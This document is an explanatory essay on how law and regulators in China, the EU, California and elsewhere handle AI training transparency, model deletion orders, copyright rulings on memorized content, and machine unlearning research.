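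An replies that transparency has value beyond supplying evidence for lawsuits. A borrower who doesn't know how a bank judges people can't adjust to its criteria, and is more likely to feel like an object than a participant. Publicity also restrains companies when the law would struggle to. After the press reported that the delivery company Meituan's time limits endangered couriers and other road users, Meituan disclosed how it calculated the limits and changed them, although a legal case would have been hard to win. But this example supports An less than it seems to, since journalists exposed the problem and no disclosure rule was involved.

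An's main proposal is to stop treating transparency as one duty. "Model-centered" transparency concerns a system's overall logic, parameters and training, while "user-centered" transparency concerns one person's result. An then assigns each measure a degree of legal force:

- Companies should publish source code and choose understandable models where they can, or explain why they don't.
- For individual explanations, filings, impact assessments and audits, the procedure should be strict but the content flexible. A company could refuse to explain its whole model if it gave a good reason. It could not normally refuse to tell a user why she got a certain result or what would have changed it.
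- Companies must always tell people that an algorithm is making the decision. This needs no difficult technology, so the law can enforce it strictly.

The proposal's second rule is close to what the Court of Justice decided in CK's case two years later. But An is too optimistic in treating Shapley values and similar methods as proof that black boxes can be opened, because those methods can give several different explanations of the same decision.

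The proposal also lets companies disclose too little about training. An defends the optional fields in the algorithm filing by arguing that models differ technically and some can't be fully explained. That is a reason not to demand an explanation of every weight, but a company can still list its data sources even if nobody understands the model. Shen also conflates the two problems. One of Shen's examples is AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players of the board game Go. Its engineers couldn't have explained its moves, but they did explain in published papers how they had trained it.

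### Four recommenders measured from outside

Zhang and colleagues instead leave the black box closed and measure its output. One of the three works for the internet regulator of Shanxi province. They doubt that officials can learn much from filings, because companies constantly change their recommendation algorithms and regulators have no real users on whom to test the code they receive.

In February 2022 they opened seven new accounts on each of four popular Chinese apps, two for news and two for short videos. On each app, they used five accounts to simulate users with a single interest, such as military affairs or food, by liking or saving everything on that subject. They used the other two as controls and only viewed the recommendations. They viewed 30 recommendations per account in each of ten sessions, for a total of 8,400 items.

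On one of the news apps, called J in the study, the account interested in military affairs got 3 military items in its first session and 29 out of 30 in its ninth. The controls' feeds stayed varied. On the other news app, different accounts on the same phone got much the same recommendations regardless of what each account liked, apparently because the app tracks the device. J also pushed strange and sensational stories, which made up 96 of the 300 items sent to the account that liked only celebrity news.

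The experiment shows that such differences can be measured, but its numbers are rough because it used only one account per interest on each app and ran for less than a week. The paper also puts the share of matching content on J in the last three sessions above 90 percent, but the shares in its table range from 57 percent for celebrity news to 91 percent for food and military affairs. The researchers conclude that J had a built-in preference for sensational stories. Someone at the company may have chosen that preference, or the model may have learned from other users that such stories get clicks. Feeds alone can't show which explanation is right, so this method is useful for model governance but doesn't answer the question about training.

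Zhang and colleagues want regulators to run large numbers of simulated users. Regulators could then check, without the company's cooperation, whether the switch for turning off personalization works or what a service recommends to children. Zhang and colleagues also suggest using the results to decide when officials should intervene in recommendations on controversial topics. A government can use the same measurements to protect users or to control what they read.

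### Models and systems in the EU AI Act

A flaw in a general model can spread to everything companies build with it, as Teng and colleagues warned in 2022. The AI Act therefore puts duties on the developer of a general-purpose model, whatever anyone later uses it for. These duties have applied since August 2, 2025, but developers of models on the market before that date have until August 2027 to comply.

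Some models have "systemic risk" and carry extra duties. The Act presumes this if training took more than $10^{25}$ calculations. A common estimate, which the European Commission also accepts, is

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where $N$ is the number of weights and $D$ is the number of training tokens. Meta's Llama 3.1, with 405 billion weights and about 15.6 trillion tokens, comes to $3.8 \times 10^{25}$ and is above the threshold. DeepSeek-V3 used only 37 billion of its weights for each of its 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives $3.3 \times 10^{24}$. It is well below the threshold, although it did at least as well as Llama on many tests. Computing power is thus a crude measure of risk, and the Commission may also designate smaller models.

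| | Duties about training | Duties about the finished model |
|---|---|---|
| All general-purpose models | Technical documentation of the design, objective, data, computing power and energy; a copyright policy; a public summary of the training content | Test results; information on abilities and limits for companies that build on the model |
| Models with systemic risk | The same | Also evaluation, including deliberate attempts to make the model fail; risk mitigation; reports of serious incidents; cybersecurity |

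The technical documentation is the most useful to anyone investigating a decision made during training. It has to include the main design choices, the reasons for them and "what the model is designed to optimise for". Similar documentation for the health-care software that Obermeyer and colleagues studied would have shown that the software predicted costs. But developers give the documentation to the Commission's AI Office or national authorities only on request, and the public has no right to see it.

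Developers that publish their weights under a free and open-source license don't have to write this documentation unless the model has systemic risk. This exemption is odd, because outsiders can't work out a model's training history from its weights. The lawmakers seem to have noticed the problem, since these developers must still provide the public summary and have a copyright policy.

An AI system is the product that people use, such as a resume screener with its prompt, cutoff and user interface. If its use counts as high-risk, the provider must manage risks, keep logs, allow for human oversight, and use training data that are relevant and sufficiently representative. So the rules for systems also govern algorithms to some extent. Only these rules would apply to CK's credit score, because a scoring formula isn't a general-purpose model.

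The Digital Omnibus, the amending law of July 2026, postponed the high-risk rules for uses such as hiring and credit to December 2, 2027, and the rules for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, to August 2, 2028. It didn't postpone the duties for general-purpose models. Until December 2027, a company that sells a resume screener built on a language model has fewer duties under the Act than the model's developer, although the company knows far more about who is being rejected.

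### The Code of Practice

The Act does not specify how thorough an evaluation or a document has to be. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, drafted by independent experts for the Commission and published on July 10, 2025, fills in many of the details. Signing the code is voluntary, and companies that follow it can use it to show that they meet their duties under the Act.

The transparency chapter of the EU's code of practice provides a standard form for technical documentation. Some of the answers on the form go to companies that build on the model, and others go only to the authorities. The copyright chapter commits signatories to respect websites' machine-readable opt-outs when they collect data. These two chapters apply to all general-purpose models, while the safety and security chapter applies only to those with systemic risk.

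Under the safety chapter, a developer assesses at least four dangers: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, loss of human control, large cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation. The developer sends the AI Office a report on the model by the time of its release, and normally has independent outside evaluators test the model too. Once the developer learns that its model was involved in a serious incident, it has between two and 15 days to send a first report, depending on the incident. It has two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to someone's health.

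Most leading Western developers signed the code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral. Meta refused, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Both must still obey the Act and show in some other way that they do.

In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked the EU to suspend the main obligations for two years because they considered the rules too heavy. Their complaint is easier to accept for a small company adapting someone else's model than for the developer of a leading model, which has to keep most of these records anyway to run its own training. The Commission's guidelines partly address the complaint, since a company that modifies a model normally becomes responsible as a developer only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing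 power used to train the original, and even then only for what it changed.

### What a public summary contains

Among the model duties, only the public summary lets an outsider learn something about the training data without asking anyone. In July 2025 the Commission published a template in which developers name the main public datasets they used, describe data they licensed, collected from users or generated with other models, and explain how they respected opt-outs and removed illegal content.

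Much of the rest is deliberately vague. For text, a developer ticks one of three sizes: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion. Two datasets in the middle range can differ in size by a factor of 10,000. For data scraped from the web, the developer lists the 10 percent of domains from which it took the most content, and smaller companies may list fewer.

A writer who wants to know whether a developer trained on the essays on her personal website probably won't find her domain on the list, though a large newspaper's will probably be there. If her essays also appeared on a big blogging platform, she will see the platform's name but still not know whether the developer took her pages. Groups representing authors, musicians and other rights holders objected in July 2025 that the template wouldn't help their members enforce their rights. The Commission didn't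 require more detail because it wanted to protect trade secrets, but the names of scraped websites are a weak example of a trade secret, at least when any competitor can scrape the same pages.

Islam and Zaman's review of open-weight releases suggests that many developers are far from explaining how they acquired their data, though it didn't measure compliance with the Act. Apertus's Swiss developers, by contrast, published a summary in the EU's format along with the model. The summary added little because they had already made it possible for anyone to reconstruct the data. The template matters most for developers that publish nothing else, but outsiders can't check those developers' summaries.

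### The Commission's powers

Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the duties for general-purpose models. It can demand documents and access a model through an interface or its source code. It can evaluate the model itself or appoint experts to do so. It can then order the developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

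Four months is too short to judge how the Commission will use these powers. Under the Digital Services Act, it took two years to get from opening proceedings against X to its first fine. The power to inspect is probably more important than the fines, because an official with access to the model and its training records could compare them with what the developer wrote. Chinese officials can already test a service before its public release, while the EU has no comparable approval for general-purpose models. But a European developer that disagrees with the Commission can challenge a published legal standard in court, which is better than having to guess why a batch of answers failed a test.

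### California's two laws

California has split training and finished models between two laws, both in effect since January 1, 2026.

SB 53 applies to the most powerful models, those trained with more than $10^{26}$ calculations, ten times the EU's threshold. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and report on their risk assessments when they release a new model. All developers of these models must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law also protects employees who report dangers. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

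The law lets each company write its own framework, and one objection is that companies can protect themselves by making vague promises. In February 2026, for example, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required for models with high cyberattack abilities. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if such a model could also act autonomously over long periods, but admitted that the framework's wording was ambiguous. Outsiders could at least dispute OpenAI's compliance because the framework was public.

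AB 2013 concerns training data and has no size threshold. Anyone who offers Californians a generative AI system released or substantially changed since 2022 must post a "high-level summary" of the datasets used to train it. The law lists 12 points for the summary to cover, including the sources or owners of the data, whether the data include copyrighted or personal material, when the developer collected them, and whether it used synthetic data. Developers may give the amount of data as a rough range. The law sets no penalty, so enforcement would have to rely on other statutes, such as California's law against unfair competition.

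xAI sued to block AB 2013 in December 2025. It argued that the law would take its trade secrets without compensation, force it to speak, and leave it unsure how much detail was enough. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued, finding that xAI had not shown it was likely to win. The complaints about secrecy and vagueness pull in opposite directions. A summary general enough to protect every trade secret would tell readers almost nothing, and a precise list of required details would cure the uncertainty but reveal more.

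Both laws also face federal opposition. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Companies differ in which rules they resist. In Europe, for example, xAI signed the chapter on testing its finished models but declined the two that deal largely with how it makes them. In California, it challenged the law on training data in court.

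## Deletion orders and copyright rulings: what a model keeps from its training

xAI's lawsuit concerns a duty to describe training data. A harder problem arises when a developer has already trained a model on data it had no right to use. A regulator or court can object to the model's origin, because the developer broke the law in making it, or to its contents, because protected material is still inside it. Origin is a matter of training and contents are a matter of the finished model, so the same weights can fail one test and pass the other.

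### Everalbum's face recognition models

Everalbum ran Ever, a photo storage app. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, alleged that the company turned on face recognition for many users without asking and kept the photos of people who had deactivated their accounts. It also alleged that Everalbum used faces from users' photos to develop technology for business customers. Everalbum settled in January 2021 without admitting or denying the allegations.

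The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* gave Everalbum 30 days to delete the photos and videos of users who had asked to deactivate their accounts. The company had 90 days to delete the face embeddings (lists of numbers that describe a face) of users who had not expressly consented to them. By the same deadline, it had to delete "any models or algorithms developed in whole or in part using" biometric information from users of its Ever app.

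Despite the word "algorithms", this definition mainly covers trained models. Backpropagation and other general training methods existed before Ever had users' photos. Everalbum could therefore keep its general training code, ask users for express consent and train a new model. If its engineers had used those photos to tune a training setting, the FTC could perhaps have called that setting an algorithm developed partly from the photos.

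The words "in part" make the order strict. Everalbum had combined users' faces with public datasets, but it had to delete the resulting models entirely. The training records mattered because they could show which photos had gone into which model. The FTC didn't need to find anyone's face in the weights or work out how much the photos of Ever's users had contributed to the models, so it didn't matter that nobody could read the weights. The main evidence of deletion was a statement that Everalbum had to swear under penalty of perjury, although the FTC could also demand records and interview staff.

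Acting FTC chair Rebecca Slaughter compared deletion orders to making companies give up money they had earned by deceiving customers, according to the law firm Weil (2021). JOLT Digest reported that Commissioner Rohit Chopra called the remedy an "important course correction" because earlier settlements had let Google and Facebook keep models derived from improperly obtained data. The FTC had used the remedy once before, in a 2019 case against the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica, according to the law firm Mintz (2024).

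A later order, from December 2023, concerned the pharmacy chain Rite Aid. According to the FTC, the chain's face recognition system had often wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters. The order banned Rite Aid from using such systems for five years. It also required the company to delete the images it had collected and any algorithms developed from them, and to direct third parties to do the same.

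### A remedy out of favor

Deletion was a common remedy under former FTC chair Lina Khan, in cases against companies such as Weight Watchers and Amazon. Hughes and Whitford (2026), in *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies*, report that the agency may be moving away from it. On March 30, 2026, Commissioner Mark Meador described such deletions as "the more extreme measures", though he said all options remained available.

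On the same day, the FTC announced a settlement with the dating site OkCupid, which had given users' photos to the AI company Clarifai in 2014. Neither that settlement nor a $10 million settlement with Disney over children's privacy required anyone to delete anything. According to the law firm Alston & Bird, the FTC has also withdrawn an order against the AI writing service Rytr because it considered the order an undue burden on AI innovation. That order concerned fake reviews, not training data.

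Clarifai certified to the FTC on April 7, 2026 that it had deleted about 3 million OkCupid photos and the face recognition models trained on them, according to The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos*. The FTC had not accused Clarifai of wrongdoing, but some Democrats had criticized the settlement as too weak, according to Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026). Clarifai had already held the photos for 12 years, so the deletion took away little of what it might have gained from them.

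### Nine German songs in GPT-4

GEMA, which licenses music for German songwriters and publishers, sued OpenAI in Munich over the lyrics of nine songs. OpenAI didn't dispute that it had trained GPT-4 and GPT-4o on the lyrics, but denied that the models contained them. It said that training had only adjusted the weights to reflect patterns in the whole dataset, and that no one could point to a set of numbers that held a particular song.

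GEMA's lawyers turned off web search and asked the chatbot questions such as "What are the lyrics of...?" It answered with recognizable lyrics, sometimes mixed with invented lines. The Munich regional court LG München I ruled out chance because of the length and complexity of the texts, and concluded that the models had memorized them (*Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell*, judgment of November 11, 2025).

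OpenAI objected that users can prompt the chatbot to produce almost any output. To demonstrate this, it gave the chatbot 13 small riddles whose answers together formed lines from two of the songs. The court thought this example helped GEMA, because GEMA's own questions contained little more than the song's title.

Copyright law covers copies in any form. An MP3 file leaves out part of a recording, and some JPEG files scatter the information about an image throughout the file, but both can still be copies. The court treated the weights the same way and said it did not need to decide how memorization works in detail. Simple tests of the model's outputs were enough, so the model's incomprehensibility was no defense.

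The court slightly overstated its case when it wrote that the models had absorbed the lyrics completely. For four of the songs, the outputs it analyzed contain only parts of the original, such as four lines of Herbert Grönemeyer's "Männer" followed by invented text. These outputs are good evidence that the models had memorized those parts, which is enough for infringement.

OpenAI also relied on an EU exception that allows copying for text and data mining, the automated analysis of works to find patterns. The court accepted that this exception can cover copies a developer makes while assembling a dataset, but not copies that remain in the model. It added that if developers can't prevent memorization, the exception doesn't cover training on protected works at all.

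The judgment forbids OpenAI to reproduce the lyrics in its models or outputs in Germany without permission, with fines of up to €250,000 per violation. OpenAI owes damages, and the court refused to give it six months to adapt. GEMA had sent its formal warning a year earlier, and OpenAI says training a new model takes about six months. OpenAI doesn't necessarily have to delete anything, since it could buy a license. An appeal is pending at Munich's Higher Regional Court, according to the case summary *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*.

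In July 2026, the same Munich court applied this reasoning to music when it ordered the generator Suno to pay damages (Rath 2026, *Klage der Gema*).

### Stable Diffusion in the English High Court

A week before the OpenAI judgment, the English High Court decided *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, a case the photo agency Getty brought over the image generator Stable Diffusion. Getty dropped its claim about the training because it had no evidence that the training took place in the UK, according to Tobitt (2025). Instead, it argued that the model was an "infringing copy" that Stability had imported.

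Getty argued that making the model's weights would have infringed its copyright if Stability had done it in the UK (Adde, 2026, *Getty Images v Stability AI*). According to the law firm Burges Salmon, Getty didn't claim that the model stored copies of its photos.

According to the legal publisher Chambers, the court held that something intangible, such as a set of weights, can be an infringing copy, but that these weights were not one because they did not reproduce Getty's images. The Suno ruling conflicts with this judgment, but it is not the direct contradiction that The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) describes. The Munich court heard evidence that people could get the original works out of the models, whereas Getty had not alleged that Stable Diffusion contained its photos.

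In December 2025 the judge allowed Getty to appeal, and Getty took its case to the Court of Appeal in 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*. If the appeal succeeds, importing a model into the UK could be unlawful because of how its developer made it, even if nobody can extract a photo from it.

An adviser to the EU Court of Justice has suggested that Google could be liable when its Gemini model's responses infringe copyright, according to Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion*. The opinion concerns the model's output, so it wouldn't necessarily settle whether the weights themselves are a copy.

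### How much stays in the weights

The technical findings in Munich and London can both be right, because a model memorizes some works and not others. Researchers can measure this for a language model by giving it the start of a passage and multiplying the probabilities it assigns to each token that follows in the original:

$$p(\text{passage}) = p(x_1) \times p(x_2 \mid x_1) \times \dots \times p(x_T \mid x_1, \dots, x_{T-1})$$

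If a model gives each of the next 50 tokens of a text a probability of 0.99, it will reproduce them exactly about 61 percent of the time. At 0.9 per token, this falls to about 0.5 percent. So no sharp line separates a model that contains a text from one that has only learned a lot from it, and a court or regulator has to decide how likely reproduction must be for the model to count as containing the text.

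In 2025, A. Feder Cooper and colleagues measured how much of various books Meta's open-weight Llama models had memorized. Llama 3.1 with 70 billion weights had memorized 42 percent of the first Harry Potter novel well enough to reproduce 50-token passages at least half the time, but little of most other books they tested. Earlier work by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues found that memorization increases with the size of the model and the number of times a text occurs in the training data. Popular song lyrics are therefore easy to memorize, because they appear on many websites.

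Stable Diffusion can't have stored most of its training images. An early version took up about 4 gigabytes and had trained on roughly 2 billion images, which leaves about 2 bytes per image. But in 2023, Carlini and colleagues tested 350,000 of the most frequently repeated images in its training data and got close copies of about 100. Testing for the image in dispute is therefore more useful than a general claim that image generators do or don't store their training images.

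### When a model counts as anonymous

Data protection authorities face the same question about personal information. In July 2024, Hamburg's authority argued that large language models don't store personal data, because they break text into tokens and learn only how the tokens relate to each other. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national authorities, took a different view in its Opinion 28/2024 that December.

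The Board requires a case-by-case assessment of whether a model trained on personal data is anonymous. The model is anonymous only if it is very unlikely that anyone could extract the data of people in the training set from it or obtain such data through queries, even by accident. The assessment has to consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

The developer has to support a claim of anonymity with documentation, including records of how it selected and filtered its training data, what it did to limit memorization, and how well the model resisted attempts to extract personal data. The test is about what the model contains, but part of the evidence comes from training, so a developer without good records could fail even if its model reveals no personal data.

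In the Board's view, the GDPR doesn't apply to the later use of a truly anonymous model, and unlawful training doesn't make that use unlawful. A face recognition model like Everalbum's might remain in use if no one could recover a face from it, though the authority could still punish the company for the training. If the model contains personal data, the authority can fine the company, order it to delete the unlawfully used data or, if proportionate, order it to delete the model.

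### Retraining only part of a model

Machine unlearning is an alternative to deleting the whole model. It aims to turn a trained model into one that the developer could have produced without certain data. Unlearning is exact if it produces each possible set of weights with the same probability as training from scratch on the remaining data would.

In 2021, Lucas Bourtoule and colleagues published a method called SISA, which reduces the computation needed for exact unlearning. The developer divides the data into separate shards, trains a small model on each, and combines the models' outputs by vote. Within each shard, the developer adds the data in slices and saves a checkpoint before each new slice.

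Suppose there are 20 shards with ten slices each, and each time the developer adds a slice, training makes one pass over all the slices added so far, including the new one. To remove a document from the seventh slice of one shard, the developer goes back to the checkpoint after the sixth slice and repeats the last four stages without the document. Those stages account for 34 of the shard's 55 slice-passes, which is about 3 percent of the original training across all 20 shards.

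The savings shrink as deletion requests accumulate. Deleting 20 documents chosen at random would affect about 13 of the 20 shards. Small models trained on separate data also tend to be less accurate than one model trained on all the data, which is a serious drawback for language models.

In 2025, researchers at Ai2 and other institutions adapted the idea to language models with FlexOlmo. Each data owner trains a separate module, and the developer can later remove that module without retraining the others. This works best if the developer knows in advance which sources might cause trouble. A company can't use it on an ordinary model already trained on one large mixture of data.

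### Adjusting the weights afterward

Approximate unlearning changes the finished weights directly. A simple version reverses gradient descent on the data to forget, so that the loss on those data rises, while ordinary training continues on other data to preserve the model's abilities:

$$\text{minimize} \quad L_{\text{retain}}(w) - \lambda L_{\text{forget}}(w)$$

Here $\lambda$ sets how strongly the developer pushes the model away from the unwanted data.

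Training the model that predicts a single number on 1, 2 and 6 gave $w = 3$, and retraining it without the 6 would give 1.5. If the developer instead only raises the loss on the 6, with a learning rate of 0.1, the weight falls from 3 to 2.7, then to 2.37, and eventually passes 1.5 and keeps falling. Training on the 1 and the 2 at the same time can counteract this, but the result depends on $\lambda$, and without retraining the developer doesn't know where to stop. The influence formula gives 2, which is closer to 1.5 than the original weight was, but still not right.

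Researchers judge an unlearning method by comparing its result with a model retrained without the data. In a 2024 benchmark called TOFU, Pratyush Maini and colleagues fine-tuned language models on questions and answers about 200 invented authors, then used unlearning methods to remove what the models had learned about some of them. Because the authors don't exist, the models can't have learned about them anywhere else. A good method should make the model's answers statistically indistinguishable from those of a model that never saw the removed authors, while preserving what the model knows about the others. None of the methods they tested did this well.

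An observer can also infer that a removed passage was once in the training data if the model's loss on it is far higher than on ordinary unseen text. For a person who wants privacy, this may be almost as bad as leaving the passage in.

### Whether removed knowledge returns

Many approximate unlearning methods suppress knowledge without removing it. In 2024, Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger made language models unlearn a set of facts, then fine-tuned them on some of those facts and tested them on others that couldn't be deduced from the first group. The models recovered 88 percent of their original accuracy on the second group.

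Compressing a model can undo unlearning. Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues found in 2024 that unlearning left models with an average of 21 percent of the knowledge they were supposed to forget. That rose to 83 percent when the researchers rounded the weights to 4 bits each, as many users do to save memory. The unlearning methods had changed the weights so little that rounding erased much of the change.

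In 2025, Bruce Lee and colleagues reported more encouraging results. They trained a new student model, starting from random or partly randomized weights, on the outputs of a model that had undergone unlearning. The removed abilities were much harder to restore in the student. This fits the experiments on subliminal learning, in which traits passed less readily between models with different initial weights. But the method requires a good deal of new training, so it loses part of its advantage over retraining.

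The outputs alone also can't prove that a developer removed the data, and Anvith Thudi and colleagues argued in 2021 that even the weights can't. For example, the perceptron that trained on B first has the same weights with or without A, so an auditor can't tell from the weights whether the developer removed A. The auditor has to check the procedure, which again requires a record of the training.

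### When one source among millions was unlawful

The strictest reading of "in whole or in part" would require a developer to delete a language model because of a single unlawful document among billions. That seems disproportionate, because retraining could take months and cost a lot of money, millions of users could lose a service, and the new model might behave almost the same. Attribution methods can't yet reliably show how much one source contributed to a large model, so a court can't easily scale the remedy to the contribution.

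OpenAI made a similar argument in Munich, pointing to the value of its technology for education and research. The court replied that the interests of third parties count only indirectly, that other companies offer such models, and that OpenAI could buy a license. German copyright law expressly limits disproportionate claims for destruction but contains no such rule for orders to stop an infringement.

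The argument can also be used against developers, because if one source makes so little difference, they could have left it out. If they never risk losing a model, the worst outcome of taking data without permission is paying for it later. In September 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 works. It also agreed to destroy the pirated files, but it didn't have to delete any models.

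Payment is a reasonable remedy for authors, who sell their work anyway. It is less suitable for someone whose face or medical history was used to train a model, because that person may never have wanted to sell it. Deleting a model makes the most sense when the whole product was built on unlawful data, as Everalbum's may have been. When unlawful data are only a small part of a general model's training data, a regulator could order compensation, the removal of the data before the next training run and, unless the weights are public, a block on the affected outputs.

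### Copies and descendants

Deletion also comes too late once others have the weights. The Everalbum order binds the company, its successors and people who work with it and know of the order, so an order like it can't bind everyone who has downloaded an open-weight model.

Other developers may also have trained new models, called students, on the original model's outputs. The definition in the Everalbum order could arguably cover a student, since its developer used the original data indirectly. But to enforce this, the FTC would need to know which models were trained on another model's outputs, and developers rarely publish that. If legality depended on what a model contains, a student that can't reproduce the lyrics or the personal data would be lawful even if it inherited most of the original model's abilities. A company could then train such a student, delete the original and keep most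 of the benefit.

Proofs of training could show that a replacement model never used the forbidden data, but they can't rule out that someone kept a copy of the old model. A regulator still has to rely on a sworn statement that no copy remains and on the threat of punishment for lying.
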